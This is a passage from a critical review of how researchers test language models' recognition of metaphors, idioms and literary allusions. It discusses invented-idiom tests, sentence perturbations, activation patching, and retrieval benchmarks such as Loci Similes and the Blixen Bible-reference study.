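None of these tests measures whether a model sees a familiar figure that isn't there. Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *FFE-HALLU*, tested this with 200 invented Persian idioms and proverbs of four kinds:

- A real saying with one word changed. "The moon won't stay behind the clouds" becomes "The sun won't stay behind the clouds".
- A real saying turned round. "A wise enemy is better than a foolish friend" becomes its opposite.
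- A new sentence with the rhythm and structure of a proverb.
- A new sentence about a figure, custom or object from Persian culture.

The researchers wrote the first two kinds by hand. GPT-4o drafted the others, and native speakers checked that they were plausible and did not already exist. Six models each answered two questions about every phrase: whether it was fake and whether it was real. In a separate task, the models had to supply a real idiom for a given meaning. The table gives the share of invented phrases that each model accepted as real, and its success in the separate task.

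| Model | Accepted when the question was "fake?" | Accepted when the question was "real?" | Supplied a correct real idiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5% | 7.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.0% | 4.5% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5% | 2.5% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.0% | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.5% | 72.0% | 22.5% |

DeepSeek-V3 accepted 126 of the inventions under one question and seven under the other. It cannot have been judging the phrases alone. A model inclined to answer "no" would produce this pattern, because "no" is wrong when the question is whether an invention is fake and right when the question is whether it is real. (An appendix to the study attaches the two questions to the opposite labels. If the appendix is right, the columns are reversed and the inclination is towards "yes", but the wording still matters just as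 much.)

The detection test contains no real idioms, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. This may have helped Qwen3-235B, which rejected most of the invented idioms but could supply a real one for only 7% of the meanings. It may have rejected phrases because it recognised few Persian idioms. GPT-4.1's low rates of accepting invented idioms are more convincing because it could also supply many real ones. Including real idioms in the test would have shown whether each model could tell them from invented ones.

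Hosseini and colleagues measure false recognition of an established saying, which is different from seeing a metaphor in literal text. "The sun won't stay behind the clouds" works as a metaphor for a truth coming out. A model that explained it that way would be wrong only if it added that it is an established Persian saying.

### Meaning without detection, and detection without meaning

A model can answer correctly in any of these formats even if it would not have noticed the figure in ordinary reading. MUNCH highlights the word to be interpreted, and asking for the "better interpretation" of an expression implies that it needs interpreting. Ichien and colleagues tried to avoid this when they asked GPT-4 to explain 55 metaphors from Serbian poetry, using the word "expression" in the prompt and never "metaphor". Raters who did not know that a model was involved preferred its explanations to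 those of college students. GPT-4 had no options to choose from, so it could not have answered by elimination. But asking a model to interpret "Love is radiance" still directs it to the one thing in the sentence that needs explaining.

When a question offers a choice of answers, a model can often eliminate the wrong one without interpreting the figure. In the Fig-QA item, it needs to know only that crowded gyms are unpleasant and that "awful" is the unpleasant answer. In MUNCH, a model would often be correct if it chose whichever replacement was more strongly associated with the metaphorical word. Tong and colleagues measured similarity by the contexts in which words appear in a large collection of text, and found that the right replacements were usually closer to the metaphorical word than the wrong ones. They had expected the opposite, because the wrong replacements match the word's literal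 sense.

People usually understand conventional metaphors such as the company ladder without noticing that they are metaphors, and a model may do the same. This may be one reason why Mistral 7B was better at judging paraphrases than at labelling metaphors in Li and colleagues' tests.

A wrong answer is also poor evidence that the model missed the figure. Asked about the Danish expression "have bread in the oven", GPT-4o-mini answered that it figuratively means having something important going on, when it actually means being pregnant. The model had noticed the figure but did not know the idiom. One of the LLaMA models replaced "shared" with "concurred" in "they all shared the emphasis". Tong and colleagues think it may have understood the metaphor and only failed to fit the word into the sentence.

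Multiple-choice tests can also underestimate what a model knows. Sørensen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini explain 100 idioms in its own words. When choosing among definitions, it had got 75 of them wrong at least once. The researchers accepted 73 of the explanations. Even if those included all of the other 25 idioms, the model had adequately explained at least 48 that it had previously got wrong.

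A test can separate the two abilities by asking about both on the same item. *M3R-Bench* (2026), which covers metaphors that combine images and text, includes items with no metaphor and first asks the model whether one is present. The model gets credit for its interpretation only if that first answer was right. This prevents a lucky or prompted reading from counting as recognition, but it also gives no credit to a model that understands a metaphor and calls it literal. Reporting the two scores separately as well would show how often that happens.

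## Altered sentences and probes of the model's internal activity

A model can give the right answer about a metaphor for the wrong reason, for example because two sentences share most of their words. To find out what a model relies on, researchers either alter a sentence and see whether the answer changes, or examine the numbers that the model computes as it processes the text.

In *Unveiling LLMs' Metaphorical Understanding*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) mainly altered the text the models read. They ran three experiments on seven models: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They first concluded that the models made little use of context or grammar. In July 2026 they published a revised version, *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*, in which they concluded more cautiously that a good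 benchmark score may come from a mixture of cues and is weak evidence of understanding.

### Shuffled words and moved metaphors

One experiment tested whether a model still reports a metaphor when the sentence is damaged. Ye and colleagues took about 2,900 sentences from MUNCH, each containing a labelled metaphor, and altered them in five ways. For "The council appealed by case stated", the altered versions were:

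- words in random order: "council case appealed stated by The"
- metaphor changed to another part of speech: "The council complainant by case stated"
- metaphor moved to the beginning: "appealed The council by case stated"
- metaphor moved to the middle: "The council by case appealed stated"
- metaphor moved to the end: "The council by case stated appealed"

The table gives the percentage of sentences in which each model detected a metaphor.

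| Model | Original | Random order | Part of speech | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.3 | 22.7 | 23.6 | 19.1 | 22.1 | 22.6 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 30.4 | 1.2 | 33.6 | 25.5 | 27.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4 | 34.7 | 12.9 | 43.7 | 36.1 | 37.9 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.9 | 7.8 | 36.9 | 30.9 | 30.8 | 30.0 |
| o3-mini | 29.9 | 5.4 | 38.6 | 25.3 | 25.9 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.7 | 12.2 | 46.4 | 39.3 | 30.9 | 36.0 |
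| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 51.8 | 53.1 | 53.7 |

Ye and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but the test included no literal sentences, so the figures measure only how often each model answered yes. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest on the original sentences, but it also reported a metaphor in half of the scrambled ones, so it may have been answering yes about half the time regardless of the sentence.

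Random word order sharply reduced the hits of five models. This is reasonable, because "council case appealed stated by The" hardly means anything, and "no metaphor" may be the right answer. Moving the metaphor had much less effect. Six of the seven models stayed within five points of their original score, and DeepSeek-R1 gained up to 11 points.

All seven models reported more metaphors when the part of speech was wrong. Ye and colleagues suggest that the models treat odd wording as a sign of metaphor. That is plausible, but WordNet supplied suitable replacements for only about 1,300 of the sentences, and the metaphors in these may have been easier to notice to begin with. The study gives no separate score for the original versions of these sentences. Making the same kind of change to literal words would be a better test. If the models then reported metaphors just as often, they would be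 responding to the oddness alone.

The low scores on the original sentences are weaker evidence of failure than they seem. An appeal "by case stated" is a procedure in English law, and "appealed" is the ordinary word for it. The corpus labellers presumably marked the word as a metaphor because people can also appeal to someone for help. Few readers would notice a metaphor there, so a model that answers "no" agrees with most of them. MUNCH favours less conventional metaphors, but its source, the VU Amsterdam corpus, has few that stand out. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) reports that ratings collected online put only 353 of the corpus's 15,155 metaphorical content words above the threshold for "novel". The differences between the columns are therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

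An earlier test, *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022), also found that word order matters for metaphor. Models read a short story containing a remark such as "The investors are squirrels collecting nuts" and chose what the speaker meant. The researchers then shuffled the story's sentences or words but left the question and answer options intact. The three best models still did reasonably well on most kinds of indirect language, but not on metaphor. Removing the story and keeping only the remark hurt their scores on metaphor much less than their scores on irony. Together these results suggest that, for metaphor, the models relied on how the words of the remark fit together.

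Such results reflect the task as much as the model. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) notes that shuffling words had little effect on results in early inference tests, and that the effect of shuffling depends on the task and on how far the words move.

### Substitutes with and without the sentence

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues tested whether models use the sentence when they interpret a metaphorical word. Each model listed twenty literal substitutes for a word such as "appealed", first with the sentence and then without it. It did the same with metaphorical substitutes for a literal word. The overlap between the two lists averaged 73% to 82% for literal substitutes and 65% to 79% for metaphorical ones. Ye and colleagues took this as evidence that the models store fixed links between metaphorical words and literal meanings, and make limited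 use of context.

Their measure of overlap is very lenient. By their definition, two lists score 1 if they share words, and otherwise get a score based on how similar their closest words are. One shared word out of twenty would therefore be enough to score 1.

One would also expect high overlap for conventional metaphors. Dictionaries list the legal sense of "appeal", so a person would probably write "petition" with or without the sentence. Novel metaphors are a better test. DeepSeek-R1's overlap on these was 75%, compared with 81% for all the metaphors. But Ye and colleagues counted a metaphor as novel if its rating was above 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the researchers who collected the ratings had used 0.5. "Arrested" in "The arrested water shone and danced" has a rating of 0.417, so it counts as novel only under the lower threshold. Without human results on the same task, it is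 hard to say whether 75% is too high.

### Distance from human readings

Ye and colleagues also compared the models' interpretations of metaphors from Fig-QA with human ones, first using multiple-choice questions. For "This blanket is as insulating as a wet tissue", the correct option was that the blanket does not keep the speaker warm. The other three were different wordings of the opposite reading, that it keeps the speaker very warm. The models scored between 46% and 52%, and Ye and colleagues concluded that multiple choice can be unreliable for testing interpretation.

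With one right option out of four, random guessing would give a score of 25%, not 50%. A model could reach 50% by detecting that the options had only two different meanings and picking one at random. That is an unlikely explanation for GPT-4, which had scored 91% in Ichien and colleagues' test when it chose between Fig-QA's two readings. GPT-4, GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 all scored between 50.77% and 50.92%, and four models guessing independently would rarely have such similar scores. A fault in the items or the answer key may have capped their scores, so the result is poor evidence against multiple-choice tests.

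For the main measurement, the model being tested wrote its own interpretation of each metaphor and a literal sentence on the same subject. An OpenAI embedding model then converted each sentence into a list of numbers that locates it in a space where sentences with similar meanings lie close together. Ye and colleagues measured how far the model's interpretation lay from the plane defined by the literal sentence and the two opposite human readings ("The computer runs fast" and "The computer runs slow"). The average distance ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4o to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B.

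The measure can detect mistakes. One interpretation of "The monks had the honor of a lawyer" was that the monks "had the privilege of legal representation", and its distance was 0.79. For "The monks had the honor of a knight", the interpretation "had a prestigious recognition" had a distance of only 0.12.

However, the plane contains both the right reading and its opposite. If a model interpreted "I have the appetite of an elephant" as "I have a very small appetite", its answer would still lie close to the plane. So the distance shows whether an interpretation is on the right subject, but not whether it is correct.

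Ye and colleagues also say 15% to 25% of the models' output was irrelevant to the concept. This figure seems to come from a second measure, the cosine of the angle between two planes, which averaged 0.74 to 0.82 (1 means the planes coincide). A cosine of 0.80 does not mean a fifth of an interpretation is wrong. Ye and colleagues also did not measure how far a second person's paraphrase would lie from the plane, so some of the distance may only reflect a different choice of words.

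### Reading the model's probabilities

Researchers can also use the probabilities that a model assigns to words, without asking it anything about metaphor. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it, so an unexpected word has a high surprisal. Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, tested whether surprisal is higher for metaphors that people rate as novel, and found a moderate correlation. On the VU corpus ratings, the rank correlation was 0.42 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.29 for Llama 3 8B.

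Momen and Zarrieß found that a word's rarity in general English, which takes no account of the sentence, predicts the novelty ratings with a correlation of 0.66, much better than the models' surprisal does. The link between surprisal and the ratings therefore doesn't show that the models register novelty. Momen and Zarrieß also followed a small model, Pythia-70M, through its training. Its surprisal matched the ratings best after only 128 training steps, when surprisal was almost the same as word frequency (a correlation of 0.95). At that stage the model had learned little more than which words are common, so its agreement with human raters is no evidence that it recognised metaphor.

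### Swapping activity between two sentences

A correlation cannot show whether a model uses the information that researchers find inside it. To test that, Li and colleagues changed the internal activity and watched the answer. As a model reads, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token, and punctuation marks count as tokens. In activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another:

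1. Run the model on "The wit is dry", followed by "This sentence is:", and save the activations. The expected answer is "metaphoric".
2. Run it on the same prompt with "The skin is dry". The expected answer is "literal".
3. Repeat the second run, replacing the activation at one token and one layer with the saved one.
4. Measure how far this shifts the model's probabilities from "literal" towards "metaphoric".
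5. Do the same for every other token and layer.

Replacing activations had a strong effect at three places in the prompt. The effects at "skin" and the final colon were unsurprising, because replacing the activation at "skin" amounts to changing the word, and the model produces its answer at the colon. The third place was the full stop after "dry", together with the token before it. The full stop is the same in both sentences, so any difference in its activation must come from the words before it. Li and colleagues suggest that the model stores there whether the sentence is metaphorical. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect was strongest at layer 11.

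*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) reviews earlier warnings that this method's results can depend on which sentences are chosen and how the effect is measured. The results show that an activation contributes to an answer in one set-up, but not how the model works as a whole.

### A subspace for metaphor

The activation at the full stop may also carry other information, such as the fact that the sentence is about wit. Li and colleagues therefore looked for a smaller part of it that was enough to change the answer. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a few directions in the space of activations, together called a subspace. They then replaced only the part of the activation that lies in the subspace:

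h′ = h − RRᵀh + RRᵀμ

Here h is the original activation and h′ the altered one. The columns of R are the 16 or 32 learned directions, and RRᵀh is the part of h that lies along them. The formula replaces that part with the corresponding part of μ, the average activation for the intended label, and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

They trained the subspace on adjective–noun pairs such as "warm coffee" and "warm welcome", adjusting R so that the replacement would flip the model's answer. Interchange accuracy is the share of new examples on which the replacement flips the answer in the intended direction. It would be 0 if the replacement had no effect and 1 if it always worked.

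Li and colleagues also used the subspace to correct wrong answers and to change the model's explanations of what an adjective meant. The table shows how often this worked.

| Model | Interchange accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Literal explanation made metaphorical | Metaphorical explanation made literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 | 86% | 12% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 71% | 34% | 9% |
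| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.64 | 65% | 28% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 45% | 19% | 10% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.69 | 61% | 16% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.83 | 61% | 47% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84 | 91% | 15% | 19% |

A simpler method, adding the difference between the average metaphorical and average literal activations, corrected 54% to 88% of the wrong answers. It did better than the subspace method on three of the seven models.

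These corrections do not make the model a better detector, because the researchers already knew the right answer and pushed the model towards it. Wrong answers may also be easier to change if the model was nearly undecided. When Li and colleagues used the simpler method on other sentences to push correct answers towards the wrong label, Llama 3.1 70B changed only 2 of 25 answers about literal noun sentences and 2 of 18 about literal adjective sentences.

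The intervention had a weaker effect on explanations, even at five times the original strength. At the original strength, it rarely changed them. In one success, Llama 3.1 8B first explained "icy" in "The pavement was icy" as "extremely cold and slippery", and after the intervention as "extremely cold and unfriendly". The simpler method turned 26% to 52% of literal explanations metaphorical, but only 3% to 28% of metaphorical ones literal. A model judged which explanations had changed, and one of the researchers agreed with 79 of the 100 labels they checked (kappa 0.60).

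### What the subspace might represent

The subspace clearly affects the answer, but it may represent something simpler than metaphor. "Wit" and "welcome" are abstract, while "skin" and "coffee" are physical, so a model could often answer from the noun alone. *Construction Artifacts in Metaphor Identification Datasets* (Boisson, Espinosa-Anke and Camacho-Collados, 2023) tested this on the adjective–noun pairs that Li and colleagues later used to train the subspace. BERT, an older language model, reached a macro-F1 of 98.3 when trained to classify the pairs, and still reached 95.3 with the adjective hidden. On the dataset from which Li and colleagues drew their other adjective set, hiding the adjective lowered the score only from 87.4 to 80.9.

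The subspace might therefore represent whether the sentence is about something abstract. Literal sentences about abstract things, such as "The idea is false", would help distinguish the two possibilities.

Li and colleagues' noun sentences help somewhat, because pairs such as "The breeze is cold" and "The breeze is ice" share a subject. In Llama 3.1 8B, they took the average difference in internal activity between metaphorical and literal noun sentences and applied it to adjective sentences. This moved the model's probabilities 67% of the way from literal to metaphorical, and 23% of the way in the other direction, which is fairly good evidence that the two kinds of metaphor share something inside that model. In Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were only 17% and 12%.

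They may still have only the answer in common, because the prompt contains labelled examples and the model may already be preparing to output "metaphoric" or "literal" by the time it reaches the full stop. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the subspace may be specific to the classification task and that the model may use another one when it writes. The changed explanations suggest that the subspace carries more than the answer, since the model was not choosing a label when it wrote them, but the effect was modest.

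Li and colleagues' evidence is stronger than Ye and colleagues', but it covers a narrower range of language. Ye and colleagues altered sentences from real texts, but the alterations changed a sentence's grammar, meaning and naturalness at once. Li and colleagues changed one word and then intervened directly on the effects of that change. This gives good evidence that these models represent some distinction closely tied to metaphor in sentences such as "The wit is dry".

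That does not show that the models would recognise a metaphor in ordinary prose. Li and colleagues say they deliberately left out more natural contexts such as poems. They also dropped a set of verb metaphors, such as "attack an argument", because the models did too badly on it for the method to work. They could only study models whose internal numbers are public, so they could not test the strongest closed models. A useful next step would be to give a model whole film reviews, without asking about metaphor, and check whether the same subspace responds to the expressions that human coders marked.

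## Finding allusions by shared words, style and similarity

Unlike a metaphor test, which needs only the passage itself, an allusion test must either supply the second text that the allusion points to or rely on the model's memory of it. Before chatbots existed, researchers wrote programs that search older literature for passages resembling a newer one. As Cameron notes, they designed most of these to find text reuse, so a high score doesn't show that a passage is an allusion.

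The programs still matter for testing language models. They show how well allusions can be found by matching words without understanding the text. To evaluate the programs, researchers have also had to collect pairs of passages that scholars consider connected.

### What stylometry measures

Stylometry is the statistical measurement of writing style. A researcher might measure sentence lengths, or count function words such as "of" and "but" or short strings of letters, and compare the results for two texts. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) lists identifying authors, linking identities and detecting plagiarism among the uses of stylometry.

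Stylometric datasets therefore usually record who wrote a text. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026), for example, contains 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages. Each record includes the text, a code for the author, and the language, genre, source and length, but has no field for allusions. The 13 earlier datasets that the paper compares with *AuthBench*, including collections of emails, blogs and newspaper opinion pieces, are also resources for identifying authors.

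Huang and colleagues tested how well 47 language and embedding models match documents by author. Given one document, the best model ranked another by the same author in its top five 25.8% of the time, compared with 19.7% for a simple comparison of letter strings. Even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model can find allusions, because a parody sermon can sound like the King James Bible without alluding to any verse, and a novelist can allude to a verse in a sentence that sounds nothing like the Bible.

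Style can sometimes reveal that a passage contains borrowed material. *Quantitative Intertextuality from the Digital Humanities Perspective* (Duan, 2025) describes a program that learned the style of the Roman historian Livy and then separated his own prose from material he had quoted. This method shows that the quoted words are unlike Livy's but does not identify their source.

Designers of allusion tests can borrow a good deal from this work. A large reference corpus shows how common a word or phrase is, which helps them judge whether two writers might have used it independently. Records of author, genre and length help them choose null items by the same author and in the same style as the allusive passages. Without this matching, a model can sometimes answer from tone alone, as when every allusive passage is solemn and archaic and every null item is modern journalism.

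The tester must add everything specific to allusion: the earlier passage, a scholar's reasons for linking it to the later one, and some evidence that the later writer could have known it. Someone must also read the null items to check that they contain no allusion, because a shared author and style do not guarantee that.

### Weighting words by rarity

Two passages that share "the" have nothing interesting in common, while two that share "smote" might. Inverse document frequency, or IDF, turns this difference into a number. If a reference corpus has N texts and a word occurs in n of them, then:

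IDF = ln(N ÷ n)

In a corpus of 800 texts, a word found in 15 scores ln(800/15), or about 4.0. A word found in 400 scores ln(2), or 0.69, and a word found in all 800 scores zero. Cameron's search for biblical allusions in Cormac McCarthy's novels uses a cut-off of 4.0 with a corpus of about this size.

To compare passages, a program gives each word a weight, its count in the passage multiplied by its IDF. This weighting is called TF-IDF. Each passage becomes a list of weights, and the program calculates the cosine similarity of two lists, a and b:

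cosine similarity = Σaᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The top line multiplies the two weights for each word and adds the products, so only shared words contribute. The bottom line corrects for the size of the lists. If no weights are negative, the result is 0 when the passages share no weighted words and 1 when their weights are in the same proportions.

Suppose "smote" occurs in 15 of the 800 texts; "door", "rock" and "opened" in 400 each; and "he" and "the" in all 800. The table compares two sentences with "He smote the door".

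| Sentence | Similarity if every word counts equally | Similarity with IDF weights |
|---|---|---|
| "He smote the rock" | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| "He opened the door" | 0.75 | 0.12 |

Each sentence shares three of its four words with the original, so counting shared words can't distinguish them. When the words are weighted, nearly all the similarity comes from "smote".

A rare shared word suggests borrowing but doesn't prove it. Two writers may both have taken "smote" from a hymn, or from a general sense of how old books sound. The method also gives little weight to allusions made in everyday words, such as McCarthy's echo of Auden's elegy for Yeats.

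Many search programs use BM25, a method related to TF-IDF that limits how much repeating a word raises a passage's score and adjusts for the passage's length. Programs for Latin and other heavily inflected languages often convert each word to its dictionary form first, so that "timens" (fearing) and "timeo" (I fear) count as the same word.

### Comparing meanings

Word matching fails when a writer replaces the source's words. A program can instead compare embeddings of the sentences. It uses the same cosine formula, but the numbers in an embedding don't stand for particular words, so two sentences with no words in common can score close to 1.

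The drawback is that passages on similar subjects also score highly. Two descriptions of a storm at sea will probably have similar embeddings whether or not the second poet had read the first. A sentence embedding also condenses the whole sentence into one list of numbers, while an allusion may take up only two or three words of the sentence.

### Allusion as a search problem

*On the Feasibility of Automated Detection of Allusive Text Reuse* (Manjavacas, Long and Kestemont, 2019) describes the difficulty of building a benchmark for allusion. The researchers used 85 sermons by Bernard of Clairvaux, a twelfth-century abbot who constantly drew on the Bible. Scholars had already identified his biblical references and sorted them into quotations, mentions and allusions. For each allusion, a program used Bernard's words as a search query and ranked 34,835 Bible verses. The researchers then checked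 how high it ranked the verse that the scholars had identified.

The researchers first had to decide which words to use as the query. The scholars had usually marked only one word of each allusion. In one sermon, for example, they marked "scientiae" (of knowledge) in a clause about a love that surpasses all knowledge, which recalls the Letter to the Ephesians. Four readers of medieval Latin divided up the 876 allusions and marked the shortest stretch of text that contained as much of each allusion as possible. The researchers dropped 147 cases in which the reader doubted the allusion or couldn't decide where it began and ended.

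Three of the readers also marked the same 60 allusions independently. They already knew that an allusion was there and which verse it came from, but their agreement was only 0.22 on a version of kappa adapted to stretches of text. Pairs of readers chose exactly the same words in 22% of comparisons, so some allusions had clear boundaries and many did not. A test that requires a model to mark the exact words of an allusion would therefore penalise it for differences that are normal among experts.

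The search results show how much information about meaning added. All these figures use dictionary forms.

| Method | Right verse among the first 20 |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 43.3% |
| Best method using embeddings alone | 31.3% |
| TF-IDF combined with embeddings | 47.6% |
| TF-IDF combined with random similarities between words | 43.5% |
| TF-IDF and embeddings, with ten words either side of the marked word as the query | 34.6% |

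The combined method, called soft cosine, counts two different words as a partial match if their embeddings are similar. It beat TF-IDF by about four points. The random version gained almost nothing, so the improvement came from the embeddings. Some of the gain may reflect spelling more than meaning, because these embeddings also capture relations between forms of a word. When the researchers left the words in their original forms, the gain rose to about eight points.

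Choosing the right words for the query mattered more. The combined method lost 13 points when the query was a fixed window of text instead of the stretch a reader had marked. A program searching a new sermon would not have a marked stretch, or even a marked word to start from.

Similarity of meaning also caused errors. In one passage, Bernard says someone saw something "descending", which alludes to the new Jerusalem coming down from heaven in the Book of Revelation. The program matched the passage instead to a verse about prophets and kings who wished to see and hear what the disciples saw and heard, because that verse contains many verbs of perception.

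Every query contained an allusion, so the experiment has no null items. Manjavacas and colleagues warn that their measures would be unsuitable for ordinary text, most of which contains no allusions. Given a passage known to contain an allusion, their best method put the right verse on a list of 20 slightly less than half the time.

Six years later, Duan still counted a shortage of reliable benchmarks among the field's main problems. Programs had meanwhile begun to find similar passages in large numbers. One project on classical Chinese reported 14 million pairs in 2024. But researchers disagree about which connections should count. Duan also warns that a program that does well on one dataset may do badly on another.

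### *Loci Similes*

*Loci Similes* (Schelb, Wittweiler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger benchmark of about 176,000 Latin passages, most of them one sentence long. Roughly half are by three later authors, the Christian writers Jerome and Lactantius and the epic poet Valerius Flaccus. The rest are by eleven classical authors, including Virgil, Cicero and Ovid. The benchmark records 1,490 links from a later passage to an earlier one.

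In one of them, Jerome describes a family's shock when a young woman takes a vow of virginity. He writes that the voice "stuck in their throat", the words Virgil had used for Aeneas facing his wife's ghost.

Of the 1,490 links, 945 come from modern commentaries on the first book of Valerius's *Argonautica*, and 270 from an earlier dataset on Jerome's letters. A word-matching program suggested the other 275. Four specialists in Latin literature checked each of these and kept only those they agreed on. They considered whether the shared words were rare, whether the expression occurred elsewhere in Latin literature and, most importantly, whether the source added something to the later passage that a reader could not get from that passage alone. Earlier scholarship documents all but one of the links. Because the specialists decided by consensus, there is no figure for how often they would have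 disagreed if they had worked separately.

The benchmark classes a link as a quotation if the passages share at least two words, in any grammatical form, close together. It classes all other links as allusions. Jerome's borrowing from Virgil therefore counts as a quotation, although many readers would call it an allusion because he transfers a scene of terror to a Christian household without acknowledging the source. The "allusion" scores below are for links with little shared wording.

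Schelb and colleagues first tested how well different methods could find the source of a later passage among all 90,546 classical passages. The table shows the average share of sources each method found.

| Method | Quotations, first 10 | Quotations, first 100 | Allusions, first 10 | Allusions, first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with dictionary forms | 64.0% | 77.6% | 12.0% | 29.4% |
| Word embeddings from LatinBERT | 56.7% | 68.8% | 10.0% | 28.1% |
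| Sentence embeddings from BGE-M3 | 50.1% | 63.5% | 7.5% | 20.6% |
| Word embeddings from Word2Vec | 14.7% | 30.6% | 0.5% | 6.8% |

BM25 did best even on allusions, where one would expect embeddings to help most, and even though the researchers had trained the sentence-embedding models on links from the benchmark. The benchmark somewhat favours word matching, since a word-matching program suggested 275 of the links, and even the allusions share 1.65 words with their sources on average. Still, sentence embeddings were a poor way to find these sources.

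Next, they tested models that read two passages together and classify the pair as a quotation, an allusion or unrelated. Comparing every later passage with every earlier one would require 7.7 billion comparisons, so they used smaller sets. On average, each set had about 159,000 pairs, of which 294 were real links. The unrelated passages came from the same works, which kept the style similar.

LatinBERT, a language model trained on Latin, had the best F1 for quotations, 0.78. mmBERT, a small multilingual model, had the best F1 for allusions, but it was only 0.13, with a precision of 0.09 and a recall of 0.37. A simple classifier using only measures of shared wording and length scored 0.46 for quotations and 0.04 for allusions. Processing the two passages together therefore helped with both types, but the models still gave far too many false alarms for allusions. Some of these may be real allusions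 that no commentator has recorded.

Schelb and colleagues combined the two steps. BM25 picked the 100 earlier passages most similar to each later one, and the model XLM-R Large judged the pairs. It flagged 1,901 pairs per set, including 185 of the 294 real links. A scholar would have to read about ten suggestions for each real link, which is tolerable for research because BM25 alone would have left 28,240 pairs to check. When BM25 picked only five passages for each later one, the model flagged 321 pairs, 127 of them real.

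Searching the whole collection would be harder than these tests. Each test set had only about 565 classical passages, and half of them were sources for something in the set. Half of the later passages contained a known link, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the full collection.

### A wrong source and a missed one

In one error, a model missed Jerome's allusion to Virgil. Jerome writes in a letter that, "as the pagan poet says", he fears everything, even what is safe ("omnia etiam tuta timeo"). He is adapting a line of Virgil's *Aeneid* about Dido, who has the same fear ("omnia tuta timens"). The model instead linked the sentence to a letter in which Cicero says "I fear everything" ("omnia timeo").

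Schelb and colleagues say that a passage with more shared wording beat the true source here, but this is only partly right. Cicero's letter has "timeo" in exactly Jerome's form, and another form of the verb nearby. But if different forms count as the same word, Virgil's line shares three words with Jerome's phrase, while Cicero's letter shares two and lacks "tuta" (safe things), the word that makes the phrase distinctive. Jerome also says that he is quoting a poet, so a reader who understood that remark would hardly choose one of Cicero's letters.

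In the second case, the model missed a link altogether. Jerome tells an opponent "te ipsum intellege", "understand yourself", then contrasts wordy coarseness with holy simplicity. The benchmark links this to Cicero's discussion of the saying "nosce te", "know yourself". The allusion takes up three of the 24 words in Jerome's passage, and the rest is about something else. Schelb and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text obscured the allusion.

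The change of verb may have mattered just as much. Jerome wrote "intellege" where Cicero has "nosce", so the two sayings share only the word "te" (you), which is too common to identify a source. A person who knows the maxim can recognise it in either wording.

A tester can turn both errors into test items. For the first, the tester could offer a model the true source alongside a decoy that repeats the most obvious words. For the second, the tester could present the same short echo alone and then inside its full paragraph. If the model finds the echo only when it stands alone, the model knows the source but has trouble noticing the echo within a longer text.

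### When little of the wording survives

*Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation* (Schelb, Wittweiler and Revellio, 2026), a follow-up to *Loci Similes*, measured how much wording survives in these links. It matched each word of the later passage with its counterpart, if any, in the earlier one. In quotations, 85% of the matched words were exact copies. In allusions, 48% were exact copies, 31% had a different grammatical form and 21% were substitutions, as when Valerius Flaccus replaced Virgil's "care" with "fears". About 92% of the words in the allusive passages had no counterpart, which helps to explain why an embedding of the whole passage is such an imprecise way to find allusions.

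Training on examples can help with such cases, as *Retrieving Biblical Intertextual References in Karen Blixen's Seven Gothic Tales* (Kovács, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers took 189 biblical references from the notes to a scholarly edition and had programs search 31,170 verses of the Danish Bible for the source of each. They grouped the references by how much wording they shared with their sources. The table shows how often the right passage was among the first ten results.

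| Method | Much shared wording (26) | Some (54) | Little or none (109) | All (189) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with normalised word forms | 100% | 57% | 11% | 37% |
| E5-large, multilingual sentence embeddings | 81% | 54% | 17% | 36% |
| DFM-large, Danish sentence embeddings, fine-tuned | 85% | 69% | 34% | 51% |

Fine-tuning on about 150 references at a time doubled the best score for the hardest group. The researchers tested the model only on passages from Blixen that it had not trained on, but the same Bible verse could appear in both the training and test data. Genesis 1:1 alone accounts for 13 of the references. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning which verses Blixen liked to use.

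The edition's notes were also incomplete as an answer key. A literary scholar re-examined 30 of the fine-tuned model's apparent errors and judged seven of the suggested verses relevant. The researchers had selected these cases, so seven in 30 does not estimate how often the notes are incomplete. For Blixen's "new Jerusalem", the notes cite Revelation and the model chose a related passage in Isaiah. The benchmark counts that as wrong, although Kovács and colleagues argue that Isaiah may still be relevant.

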